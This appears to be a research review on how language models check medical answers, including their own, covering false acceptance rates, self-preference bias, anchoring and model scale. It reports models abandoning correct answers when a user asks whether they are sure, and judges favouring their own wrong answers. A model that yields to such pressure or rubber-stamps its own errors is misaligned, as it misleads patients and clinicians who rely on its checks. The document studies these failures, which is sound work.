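Users often check an answer by asking the model whether it is sure. When Felizzi and colleagues put similar pressure on a frontier model answering image questions, it changed most of its answers. On text-only questions, the reported effects range from none to a clear loss of accuracy.

Samsel and colleagues (2026) put the question to ten models that had just diagnosed written case descriptions, without giving them any new clinical information. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) reports that overall accuracy fell because the models changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. It does not give the size of the drop.

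The effect was much weaker in *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, which used 376 exam questions. ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok and Qwen changed between 4% and 8% of their answers after a follow-up question. Grok changed the most answers (30) and ended with two fewer correct. DeepSeek changed 15 and ended with one more correct. Scores moved so little that the follow-up question exposed few errors and did little harm.

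An older experiment shows how much the response can vary among one company's models. *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills* used 40 questions on subjects such as ethics, communication and patient safety. OpenAI's o1-preview changed 12 of its 40 answers when asked whether it was sure, and its score fell from 90% to 78%. The later o1 changed none, and neither did GPT-4, GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper presents o1's consistency as an advance. A model that never changes its answers keeps the right ones but also every wrong one, so its false acceptance rate on this test is 100%.

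### Short statements and the opposite error

Some models reject claims too often when judging single medical facts. *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Medical Knowledge Judgment Dataset (MKJ), a test built from the Unified Medical Language System, a large database of medical terms and the relations between them. Each item is a one-step claim, for example that a certain drug is unsafe for people with a certain disease. For every true statement, the researchers made three false ones by replacing the last term with a random term of the same type.

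The table converts their results into error rates. Where it names a family, the figures are averages over the models tested.

| Models | True statements rejected | False statements accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLaMA-13B (medical) | 21% | 15% | 82.0% |
| Meditron-7B (medical) | 26% | 16% | 79.0% |
| GPT family (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o) | 31% | 12% | 78.5% |
| Claude 3 family | 22% | 23% | 77.5% |
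| Phi-3 family | 37% | 27% | 68.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 52% | 21% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3 family | 61% | 23% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 family | 54% | 37% | 54.5% |

All of these models are now several generations old. They rejected true statements more often than they accepted false ones, except for the Claude 3 family, which made both errors about equally often. The small Llama models showed nearly the opposite bias to the small vision-language models in VeriMap, which leaned towards acceptance.

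Li and colleagues suggest that the models reject what they are unsure of because they lack medical knowledge. How the test was built probably matters too. Random substitution produces many claims that are easy to dismiss, such as that a vitamin tablet contains Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, though GPT-4o-mini accepted that one. The true statements follow templates and can sound odd. GPT-4o-mini rejected one that names the gastrointestinal tract as the main site of a benign tumour of the bile duct. By contrast, a model's own wrong answer is fluent, fits the question, and was plausible enough for the model to generate.

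The direction of error therefore depends on the task, and models that search clinical notes for mistakes can also flag too many. Testing a verifier on made-up errors can mislead developers. A GPT model that accepts 12% of random false statements might accept far more of its own mistakes, and developers can't estimate how many from the MKJ results.

*Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) tested GPT-4o on both kinds of task. One test used 20 short claims, half true and half false, mostly about the uses and side effects of drugs. GPT-4o agreed with three pharmacists on all 20. OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model, agreed on 19, wrongly rejecting one true claim. These are good results, but the test included only ten false claims. A verifier that accepts 26% of false claims on average would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting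 all ten.

In the study's main scenario, GPT-4o checked its own answer to a fictional 23-year-old woman who thought she might be pregnant while taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The answer first advised her to stop the drug after a positive pregnancy test, but concluded that she should stop at once, as the pharmacists advised. GPT-4o rated all 13 claims it found in the answer as true. When prompted separately to find contradictions, it missed this one and proposed improvements such as mental health support. This is a single case, but the error concerned urgency and consistency, which a check of isolated facts could easily miss.

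### Self-checks by 2026 models

No one appears to have published a false acceptance rate for a 2026 frontier model checking its own answers to clinical text. The GPT-5.5 results on MetaMedQA show that newer models can assess themselves much better than older ones, but those results come from confidence scores the model gave with its answers, not from a verifier judging a fixed candidate answer.

The closest experiment is a small part of *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management* (Eroğlu and Eroğlu, 2026). Eroğlu and Eroğlu, both specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology, wrote 60 fictional cases of abnormal cervical screening results and asked GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 what to do next. On 12 deliberately difficult cases, they then gave each model a checklist and told it to review its recommendation and correct it if necessary. They ran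 each case three times per model, for a total of 108 reviews. The models made few corrections and introduced no new unsafe errors.

A model can make few corrections because it overlooked its mistakes or because it had made hardly any. In the main test, which used the same initial prompt on all 60 cases, GPT-5.3 made no unsafe major errors and Gemini 3 Flash made them in about 1% of its responses, so these models had few serious errors to correct. DeepSeek V3.2 made such errors in 25% of its responses, so its lack of corrections is more worrying.

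## Why does a model miss its own errors?

Suppose a model attributes the 51-year-old man's weak heart to coronary artery disease, then approves this diagnosis when it checks the answer in a new conversation. It may not have learned that a fast rhythm can weaken the heart over time, in which case it is no better able to judge the answer than it was to give it. It may have learned this but be swayed by a plausible diagnosis already written down, an effect known as anchoring. It may favour the answer because the text resembles its own output. Or it may fail to use the evidence, such as the irregular rhythm in this case or a visible lesion in a question about a scan.

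Jin and colleagues tested several of these explanations on the six small vision-language models in VeriMap. Their results best fit the missing-knowledge explanation, if "knowledge" includes the ability to read the scan, and suggest that anchoring plays a smaller role. Most research on whether models favour their own style uses non-medical tasks and older models.

### Solving the question again without seeing the answer

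Hiding a model's earlier wrong answer rarely led it to the right one, which suggests that anchoring is not the main problem. Jin and colleagues took 1,503 wrong answers from all six models and gave each model the same image and question again, without its earlier answer. Of the new answers, 125 (8.3%) were right, 1,138 (75.7%) repeated the original error or were compatible with it, and 240 (16.0%) were wrong in a different way or unclear. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 79.0% for repeated or compatible errors.

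Errors in marking explain little of this. When the researchers marked the old and new answers again, only five of the 1,503 original answers were right, and without those five the correction rate was 8.0%. The rate was 13.9% on questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. Switching answers on such a question always corrects the error, so in about 86% of cases the model must have repeated its mistake or given no usable answer.

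These models never saw the earlier answer, so it could not have anchored them. They usually made the same error anyway, which means anchoring can't be the main reason they miss the right answer.

However, the model in this experiment has to produce an answer, while a verifier only has to judge one. Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognise facts they can't yet produce, so a model that fails to find the right diagnosis might still reject a wrong one. A second experiment, on PMC-VQA, comes closer to verification. Jin and colleagues had the model answer again with the old answer hidden, and withdrew an acceptance whenever the two answers disagreed. The false acceptance rate fell from 72.5% to 64.9%, a reduction of only about a tenth, while the false rejection rate rose from 14.8% to 18.7%.

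A model that repeats an error may still have the relevant knowledge. In the PMC-VQA experiment, the models answered the original prompt again at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely next word each time. The result shows that a second attempt of this kind rarely helps, but a model that repeats a wrong answer under those conditions might still give the right one if asked differently.

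Research outside medicine also links a model's ability to check answers to its ability to produce them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open-weight models choose between a right and a wrong answer. Models that were better at solving the problems were also better at choosing the right answer, with correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for programming. General ability could explain some of this link, since a stronger model may be better at both tasks without one depending on the other.

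### Signs that a visible answer still matters

Missing knowledge can't explain every false acceptance. In the answer-swapping test, Phi-4-Multimodal usually accepted both "yes" and "no" to the same question. A model with a fixed but mistaken belief about the scan would accept one and reject the other, so Phi-4-Multimodal must have been responding partly to the answer it saw. The test can't show whether that answer changed its reading of the scan or whether it tends to say "correct" when unsure.

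Another experiment roughly measures the size of the effect. In MirageCheck, the fix that Jin and colleagues propose, a model describes the relevant part of the image before it sees two competing answers. On PathVQA, showing the answers first raised the false acceptance rate from 52.8% to 55.8%. The increase was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.6 points), but small compared with the 52.8% rate that remained when the description came first.

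Anchoring may be stronger when the answer appears as part of the model's own preceding output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often models correct an error in their own output with how often they correct the same error when it comes from someone else. The difference, called the blind spot, was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5% for 14 open models and notes that adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%.

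Such a small prompt couldn't have taught the models anything, so they must already have had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. But the benchmark was designed to test errors that a model can correct under other conditions. VeriMap's wrong answers include many that the models may be unable to correct, and its verifiers received each answer in a new conversation, as a proposal to judge. The two sets of results are compatible because a new conversation can remove the blind spot that comes from a model continuing its own text, but can't supply missing medical knowledge.

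### Do verifiers ignore the image?

The first version of the VeriMap paper proposed a different explanation, which it called the "lazy verifier". The idea was that the model examined the scan when answering the question, but when checking the answer, it mostly judged whether the text sounded plausible.

The researchers compared how much attention each model gave to the image when answering and when verifying. They also compared gradients, which indicate how strongly a model's output depends on its input. Both measures were lower during verification for all seven question types. The researchers described the link as correlational and their explanation as a hypothesis, but in the abstract they wrote more firmly that the analysis confirmed that verifiers "under-attend to image evidence".

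There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. The verifier's prompt contained a proposed answer and instructions for the verdict as well as the question, so more text competed with the image for attention. The drop in image use was also especially large for counting and measurement questions, yet verifiers accepted fewer wrong answers there than on any other type. If neglect of the image were the main cause of false acceptance, those questions should have had some of the highest false acceptance rates.

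In the latest version, the researchers tested whether verifiers use the image by replacing each question's scan with the most similar different image they could find, almost always from the same question set and question type. According to the appendix, verifiers still accepted 784 of the 1,055 wrong answers they had accepted with the original scan (74.3%) and 970 of the 1,218 right ones (79.6%).

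At least a fifth of the acceptances in each group disappeared, so the image does seem to affect the verdicts. The high retention rates are harder to interpret, because a similar scan may show the same abnormality, so even a careful verifier could reasonably give the same verdict. Jin and colleagues therefore do not conclude that verifiers ignore the image. Their revised explanation is that verifiers have access to the image but often miss the specific evidence that would distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

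### Showing the verifier where to look

Perhaps the verifier looks at the wrong part of the image. *Localizing Before Answering* reports that medical image models often rely on language patterns or irrelevant areas of a scan when they answer questions about disease. If looking at the wrong area also causes bad verdicts, pointing the verifier to the relevant area should help.

Jin and colleagues tried this on 194 model-question pairs from SLAKE, which includes boxes around relevant regions. They either marked the region on the scan or cropped the scan to it. Marking lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points and of right answers by 6.4. Cropping lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 13.7 points and of right answers by 23.8. The models accepted fewer answers overall but did not become clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

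The sample is too small to rule out a useful benefit from marking. The confidence interval for the change in the gap between right and wrong answers runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 11. Cropping also removes the surrounding anatomy, which a model may need to identify, for example, which side of the body is shown.

A simpler experiment tested whether the kind of information mattered. The researchers chose 40 SLAKE images with one boxed region each and asked whether the centre of the box was left or right of the image's midpoint, or above or below it. Five models judged two opposite answers to each question, with no extra fact, with the coordinate that settled the question, or with the other coordinate, which was true but useless. For a left-or-right question, the useful coordinate was the horizontal one.

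| Extra fact | Correct verdicts among all attempts | Correct verdicts among clear verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.25% | 54.80% |
| Irrelevant coordinate | 44.25% | 52.88% |
| Coordinate that settles the question | 57.25% | 60.42% |

Only the relevant coordinate helped. It raised the share of correct verdicts by 9 points compared with no fact and by 13 points compared with the irrelevant coordinate. The researchers chose this measure, which counts missing and unclear verdicts as failures, after seeing how often outputs were missing. The advantage was still at least 8 points when they filled in the missing outputs in the least favourable way.

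Even with the relevant coordinate, which settled the question, the models still got about four in ten of their clear verdicts wrong, when guessing would get half wrong. These models often failed to use the right evidence when they had it, so finding it can't be the only difficulty. The questions needed no medical knowledge, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a decisive clinical fact would help.

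### Early research on self-preference

Researchers have also asked whether models favour text because they wrote it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model on summaries of news articles. Each model saw one of its own summaries beside one by a human or another model. The researchers asked it to pick the better summary and, in a separate prompt, to identify its own. They ran each comparison in both orders, and Llama 2 reversed 89% of its preferences when the order changed.

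GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 could distinguish its own from others with 73.5% accuracy. After further training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own work more than 90% of the time. Across differently trained versions, those that recognised their own summaries better also favoured them more. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that recognition causes the preference, though they acknowledge that the correlation alone doesn't prove it. In one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference when the researchers swapped the authorship labels.

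Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human preferences as the standard. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two models. In simplified form, their measure is:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own reply | humans prefer that reply) − P(judge picks the other reply | humans prefer the other)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other reply. The difference gives it a score of 0.520. A judge that agreed with people equally often in both situations would score 0.

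Wataoka and colleagues attribute a model's preference for its own text to familiarity. They measured each reply's perplexity, which is lower the more predictable the text is to the model. Most of the models they tested rated predictable replies more highly than people did, whether or not the model had written them. A model's own text is predictable to it, so it could favour that text without recognising it as its own. The researchers didn't test this explanation on GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

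In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much models overrate their own work by subtracting the true quality of a model's output from the score the model gave it. They tested six models on translation, writing and mathematics as each repeatedly revised its work. In a small human check of translations from Yoruba, GPT-4 initially overrated its work by 8.1 points on a 25-point scale, and by 14.6 after ten revisions. The human scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may favour text in their own style. But their measure uses only a model's own output, so it can't distinguish a model that favours its own text from one that overrates all text.

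### Better controls in 2025 and 2026

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own responses with separate "gold" judgments of their quality. It identifies writing style and the data used in later training as factors that affect self-preference.

Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by using questions with known answers. Most of the self-preference they found in strong models was justified. But when their own answer was wrong and the alternative was right, stronger models chose their own more often than weaker models did. In such cases, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on factual questions.

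A model that prefers its own wrong answer may find another model's wrong answer just as convincing, so the preference alone doesn't show that authorship matters. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reran the experiment with that comparison added. On factual questions that Qwen2.5-72B had answered wrongly, the model gave its own answer a 62% chance of being the better one. It gave another model's wrong answer about a 43% chance when that answer replaced its own. Only the 19-point difference, based on 50 questions, could reflect a preference for its own work.

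Across 37,448 comparisons on nine datasets, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries. Some self-preference remained elsewhere, including in 7 of 11 models on the factual questions. These results greatly weaken the case that self-preference is a general cause of bad verdicts, but don't eliminate it.

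*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found no significant self-preference after its controls. It removed differences in writing style by having each model choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices half the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the models did have distinctive selections they could have favoured.

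The models scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt labeled it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model. The increase was the same whether or not the label was true. VeriMap's verifiers saw no such label, so this effect can't explain their false acceptances, but it could matter when a developer tells a model that it is checking its own work.

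### Shared blind spots or familiar style?

Jin and colleagues name shared blind spots and answer style as possible causes of the own-answer effect in VeriMap, but their data can't separate the two.

The verifier saw only the image, the question and the proposed answer. If two models had written the same wrong answer, the verifier would have received the same prompt, so authorship could not have affected its verdict. The own-answer effect must therefore come from differences in the content or wording of the models' wrong answers. Content and wording are hard to separate in a short diagnosis. If a model misreads a scan as showing pneumonia, the word "pneumonia" will also be predictable to that model, so low perplexity could reflect either familiar wording or the misreading.

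Style seems the less likely explanation here, because the prompt asked for concise answers, which leave little room for a recognisable way of writing. When Panickssery and colleagues showed models one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could identify its own with any success, and a summary offers far more clues than a few words about a scan. Style could matter more in longer answers. All eight of the 2026 models that Ansari and colleagues tested favoured their own answers to clinical questions.

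The follow-up with equal numbers of right and wrong answers doesn't settle why a model misses its own errors. After adjustment, Qwen3-VL accepted its own wrong answers about 14 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and its own right answers 13 points more often than other models' right answers. This looks like a general preference for its own style, but knowledge could produce the same pattern. A model's own right answers come from questions it could answer, while other models' right answers include some that it couldn't have produced and may not recognise as correct.

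Outside medicine, Lu and colleagues found that a verifier accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions more closely resembled its own, even when those models came from a different family. The cause is similarly unclear, since such models might make the same mistakes as the verifier, write in similar ways, or both.

Rewording the answers would help separate the causes. A researcher could have another model rewrite each wrong diagnosis without changing its meaning, then see whether the original model still accepted it. If the model now accepted its own errors only as often as it accepts other models' errors, style would be the likely cause. Developers could then reduce the problem by rewording answers before checking them. If acceptance stayed high, the verifier would need information or abilities that the generator lacked.

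## Do larger models verify medical answers better?

A larger model usually knows more medicine, so it should reject some wrong answers that a smaller model would accept. But it may be no better at catching its own mistakes, because they come from the questions that its extra knowledge didn't help it answer.

A larger model can improve on a smaller one in three ways that are easily confused: it can make fewer errors, catch more errors in a fixed set, or catch a larger share of the errors it still makes. Suppose a small model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and accepts 70% of its wrong answers, so 280 errors get through. A larger model gets 150 wrong and accepts 80% of them, so 120 get through. The larger model is safer to use, but its self-check is worse because it rejects only 20% of the model's errors, compared with 30% for the small model.

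Larger and newer models generally make fewer errors, as the results for GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.5 on MetaMedQA showed. Medical studies of how model size affects verification mostly use fixed sets of errors that the tested models did not make themselves. Most evidence on models' own remaining errors comes from mathematics and general knowledge.

### Clinical notes that differ by one sentence

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on pairs of clinical notes. The notes in each pair were identical except for one sentence, which was wrong in one of them. The altered note might name the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection. Each model saw one note at a time and had to say whether it contained an error. The 680 pairs came from four test sets, two in English, one in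 Chinese and one in Japanese. Every model ran with two prompts and two sampling methods, and the results below are averages over these four configurations.

The main measure is the both-correct rate, the share of pairs in which the model flags the altered note but not the original. Tossing a coin for each note would get both right 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5).

Researchers more often report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged notes that really contain an error) with recall (the share of erroneous notes that the model flags):

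F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always prints "error" flags every altered note, so its recall is 1. Half of its flags are right, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 2/3, which looks respectable. But it never clears an original note, so its both-correct rate is 0. Some real models came close to this. On the larger English set, the three models with the highest F1 (Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B) had the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%.

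The table shows the three model families that Zhang and Beheshti tested at several sizes. The two error rates and the balanced accuracy are calculated from the sensitivity and specificity they reported.

| Model | Altered notes missed | Original notes flagged | Balanced accuracy | Both-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 16.5% | 72.2% | 55.7% | 17.0% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 43.6% | 50.6% | 52.9% | 12.1% |
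| Qwen 3-32B | 30.6% | 48.6% | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 15.9% | 82.5% | 50.8% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 29.1% | 65.5% | 52.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 36.4% | 48.6% | 57.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 5.8% | 92.8% | 50.7% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 14.8% | 79.0% | 53.1% | 10.2% |

The largest model in each family did best, although Qwen 3-8B did worse than the 4B version. The gains were modest. Going from 3 to 70 billion parameters raised Llama's balanced accuracy by less than seven points.

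The larger Llama and Gemma models verified better than the small ones because they flagged fewer sound notes, even though they missed more errors. The smallest models caught most of the errors by flagging nearly everything, so counting only missed errors would suggest that verification gets worse with size.

Thirteen of the 15 models had an average both-correct rate below 25%, the rate expected from coin flips. Their verdicts can still be more informative than a coin flip, because the two notes in a pair are almost the same. A model therefore tends to give both notes the same verdict, which always counts as a failure. Qwen 3-4B has a both-correct rate of only 17%, but its balanced accuracy is slightly better than chance. Across all combinations of model and test set, the both-correct rate averaged 73% of what it would have been if the two verdicts had been independent. The low rates do show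 that the models often failed to respond to the one sentence that differed between the notes.

Prompt wording and sampling could matter more than model size. On the smaller English set, Llama 3.1-70B's both-correct rate ranged from 9.0% to 45.2% across the four configurations. Its average was 18.7 points higher than the 3B model's on that set but 1.0 point lower on the Chinese set. Over-flagging was the most common failure overall, but it also depended on the prompt. When the prompt told models to prefer "no error" in ambiguous cases, seven of the 15 went from flagging too many notes to too few on at least one test set.

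Medical training helped in four of five comparisons between models of similar size. MedGemma 27B reached a both-correct rate of 23.1%, compared with 10.2% for the general-purpose Gemma 3-27B, and also beat the much larger Llama 3.1-70B. Part of its gain over Gemma came from flagging fewer notes, and balanced accuracy rose less, from 53.1% to 58.6%. MediPhi 4B did slightly worse than the general-purpose Phi-4-mini.

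The models also had to quote the evidence for their verdicts. Zhang and Beheshti looked at pairs from the larger English set in which a model flagged both notes as wrong. In about 70% of these failures, the model had quoted the altered sentence when judging the altered note, far more often than if it had picked a sentence at random. In 38%, it quoted the relevant sentence in both notes. They conclude that the models can locate an error but can't judge it. However, the altered sentence often states a diagnosis or a treatment, and a model that reports an error may quote such a sentence even if it hasn't detected the error. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that this could explain some of the result.

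They also tested one commercial model, GPT-5 mini, on the larger English set. Its both-correct rate was 42.3%, compared with 24.3% for the best open model, and its balanced accuracy was 69%. This is a clear improvement, but GPT-5 mini still misjudged at least one note in most pairs. OpenAI doesn't disclose the model's size, so it can't be included in the comparison by number of parameters.

The models judged notes they had not written, containing errors that someone had inserted, so the study did not test self-verification. It suggests that a larger model is somewhat better at judging a fixed set of errors, but it can't show whether that model would catch its own errors.

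### Planted false statements

Omar, Sorin and colleagues ran a much larger test with planted errors, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They gave language models health myths from Reddit, invented clinical cases, and real hospital discharge notes into which doctors had inserted one false recommendation. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

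According to Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while several other models, including Gemma 3-4B, accepted more than 60%. A second news report, *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, says that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. There were exceptions, including a mid-sized model that did better than its size would suggest. Both reports describe 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, mentions nine models and more than a million prompts.

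The reports omit how often the models flagged sound advice, so their results may not support larger models more strongly than the paired notes do. A model can accept few false statements because it accepts few statements of any kind. MediPhi accepted no false statements, and Dennstädt explains that it refused to answer almost all the prompts.

Such rates can be unstable. Gemma 3-4B accepted more than 60% of the planted statements, but in Zhang and Beheshti's test it flagged 94% of the altered notes and nearly all of the originals. Whether it accepted or flagged text by default seems to have depended on the prompt and the material. Acceptance also varied greatly with the type of text. The 20 models accepted 46.1% of the false statements in discharge notes but only about 8.9% of the Reddit myths when the prompt added no argument for them.

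Although GPT-4o's acceptance rate was only 10.6% on this task, it must have accepted at least 55% of its own wrong answers in Zhan and colleagues' PubMedQA experiment. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a developer who saw only the first figure could badly overestimate how well GPT-4o would check itself.

### Verifiers with access to medical literature

Size might matter less when a verifier can consult evidence instead of relying on what it learned in training. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with answers about mental health and pregnancy care in which clinicians had marked factual errors. The system split each answer into claims and searched 30.3 million passages from medical publications for the ten most relevant to each claim. A verifier then decided whether the passages supported the claim, refuted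 it, gave conflicting evidence or gave none.

The table shows how many of the clinicians' errors each verifier labelled "refuted" on a subset that other clinicians had double-checked.

| Verifier | Parameters | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 | 24 billion | 34.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 8.1% |
| MedGemma | 27 billion | 16.3% |
| Qwen3.6 | 27 billion | 22.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 19.8% |
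| GPT-5.4 | not disclosed | 25.6% |

The smallest model caught the most errors, and Mistral Small 4 caught fewer than its much smaller predecessor. Letting GPT-5.4 reason longer didn't help. At the highest setting it wrote about eight times as much reasoning as at the lowest and still caught 25.6% of errors.

These results don't show that Mistral Small 3 is the best verifier. The percentages are consistent with a set of 86 errors, so its lead over GPT-5.4 would be only eight errors. Huang and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.7 to check the verifiers' reasoning step by step. It found no fault in 89% of GPT-5.4's explanations, the best result of the six, and in 64% of Mistral Small 3's, the worst. Huang and colleagues therefore attribute most of Mistral's lead to lucky guesses. Newer and larger models generally did better on this check of their reasoning.

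Poor evidence may have hidden some of the larger models' advantage. Even with the best search method, only 14.5% of the retrieved passages met all of the researchers' quality criteria, and a verifier can't refute a claim with passages that don't address it. Scoring also affects the share of errors GPT-5.4 catches, which rises from 25.6% to 55.8% if "no evidence" and "ambiguous" also count as catching an error, but fewer than half of its warnings are then correct.

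### The errors that a larger model still makes

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied how self-verification changes with scale, mostly on mathematics. Their central measure, the generation-verification gap, is essentially the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues later used. A model that is already 98% accurate can gain at most two points, however good its check is. Song and colleagues therefore also used a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement:

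relative gap = gap / (100% − accuracy of all answers)

They calculated this for each question and averaged the results. As a rough illustration, the lenient verifier in the earlier example had a relative gap of about 15%, because it removed 3 of the 20 points of error.

On mathematics, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute, at least when the model explained its reasoning and scored each answer. Larger models thus filtered out a larger share of their own errors. The absolute gap showed no such trend. In one comparison of Qwen-2 models, it was 0.6 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 2.8 at 1.5 billion, 2.0 at 7 billion and 2.1 at 72 billion.

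Song and colleagues also varied the generator and the verifier separately. The gap grew with a larger verifier and shrank with a larger generator. They attribute the decline to stronger models making errors that are harder to detect, but some of it may simply reflect that a more accurate generator can leave less room for improvement. Still, the experiment shows why results on a fixed set of errors don't carry over to self-verification, where the generator and verifier change together.

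Other evidence also suggests that plausible errors are harder to reject. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a language model judged wrong answers it had not written. It accepted 2% of those unrelated to the question, 11% of the easy ones and 31% of the hard ones. The paper's signal detection statistics for the model's own wrong answers (d′ = 1.78 and c = −1.14) imply, under the standard formulas, that it accepted about 60% of them. The experiment didn't compare model sizes, but if a larger model's remaining errors are more plausible, it could accept a larger share of them even as its judgment improves.

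### Factual questions and newer models

The results on factual questions are less encouraging and more relevant to medicine. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a general-knowledge test. Accuracy rose from 13.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 41.5% at 72 billion, but the gap, meaning the accuracy gained by filtering the models' answers, stayed below one point at every size.

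Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognise facts they can't yet produce, which seems to conflict with this. But their tests supplied the wrong answers, while Song's models had to reject answers they had just produced. Song and colleagues also based the check on the probability a model gave to the word "Correct", a method they had found unreliable in some smaller models. A better check might have found a somewhat larger gap.

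Some kinds of checking may require a minimum level of ability. On small Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from checking their own solutions, even though checking a Sudoku is simple in principle. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, but using its own checks to filter its solutions raised its accuracy by 17 points. A clinical check that takes several steps of reasoning might also become useful only in larger models.

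Song and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lu and colleagues examined 21 models with this training, also on non-medical tasks. Larger verifiers gave more correct verdicts overall and rejected fewer right answers, but the share of wrong answers they accepted changed irregularly with size and often rose. More accurate models gained no more from checking their own work than less accurate ones did.

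Training the Qwen3 models to reason greatly improved their accuracy but also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers. They became better at judging answers from other model families, so they hadn't simply lost the ability to verify.

One possible reason is that such models already check their work while answering. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1 to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An error in a Qwen3 answer has often passed one check already, so a second check by the same model is less likely to catch it. This would also explain why Song and colleagues saw self-verification improve with scale, since the older models they tested rarely checked themselves unprompted. The evidence is only a correlation, and a phrase such as "wait" doesn't prove that a model checked anything.

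### Confidence in wrong answers about medical images

Some medical research compares how models of different sizes treat their own errors, but it measures their confidence in an answer, not whether they judge it correct. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open-weight vision-language models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on three sets of questions about medical images, mostly from radiology. Each model answered every question 20 times. Its confidence was the share of attempts that gave its most common answer, counting equivalent wordings as the same answer.

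The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's averages. If a model's accuracy is a and its average confidence is c, its average confidence when wrong must be at least (c − a) / (1 − a). It would equal this minimum if the model were 100% confident in every right answer, and would be higher if the model were less confident in any of them.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Minimum average confidence when wrong |
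|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 87% |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 49% |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 51% |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 48% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 36% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 53% |

Byun and colleagues tested eight models and found that larger ones were usually more accurate, with InternVL3-38B as an exception, but all eight were overconfident. They made 15 comparisons between smaller and larger models of the same family on different types of question. The larger model had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy in eight comparisons and a wider gap in seven.

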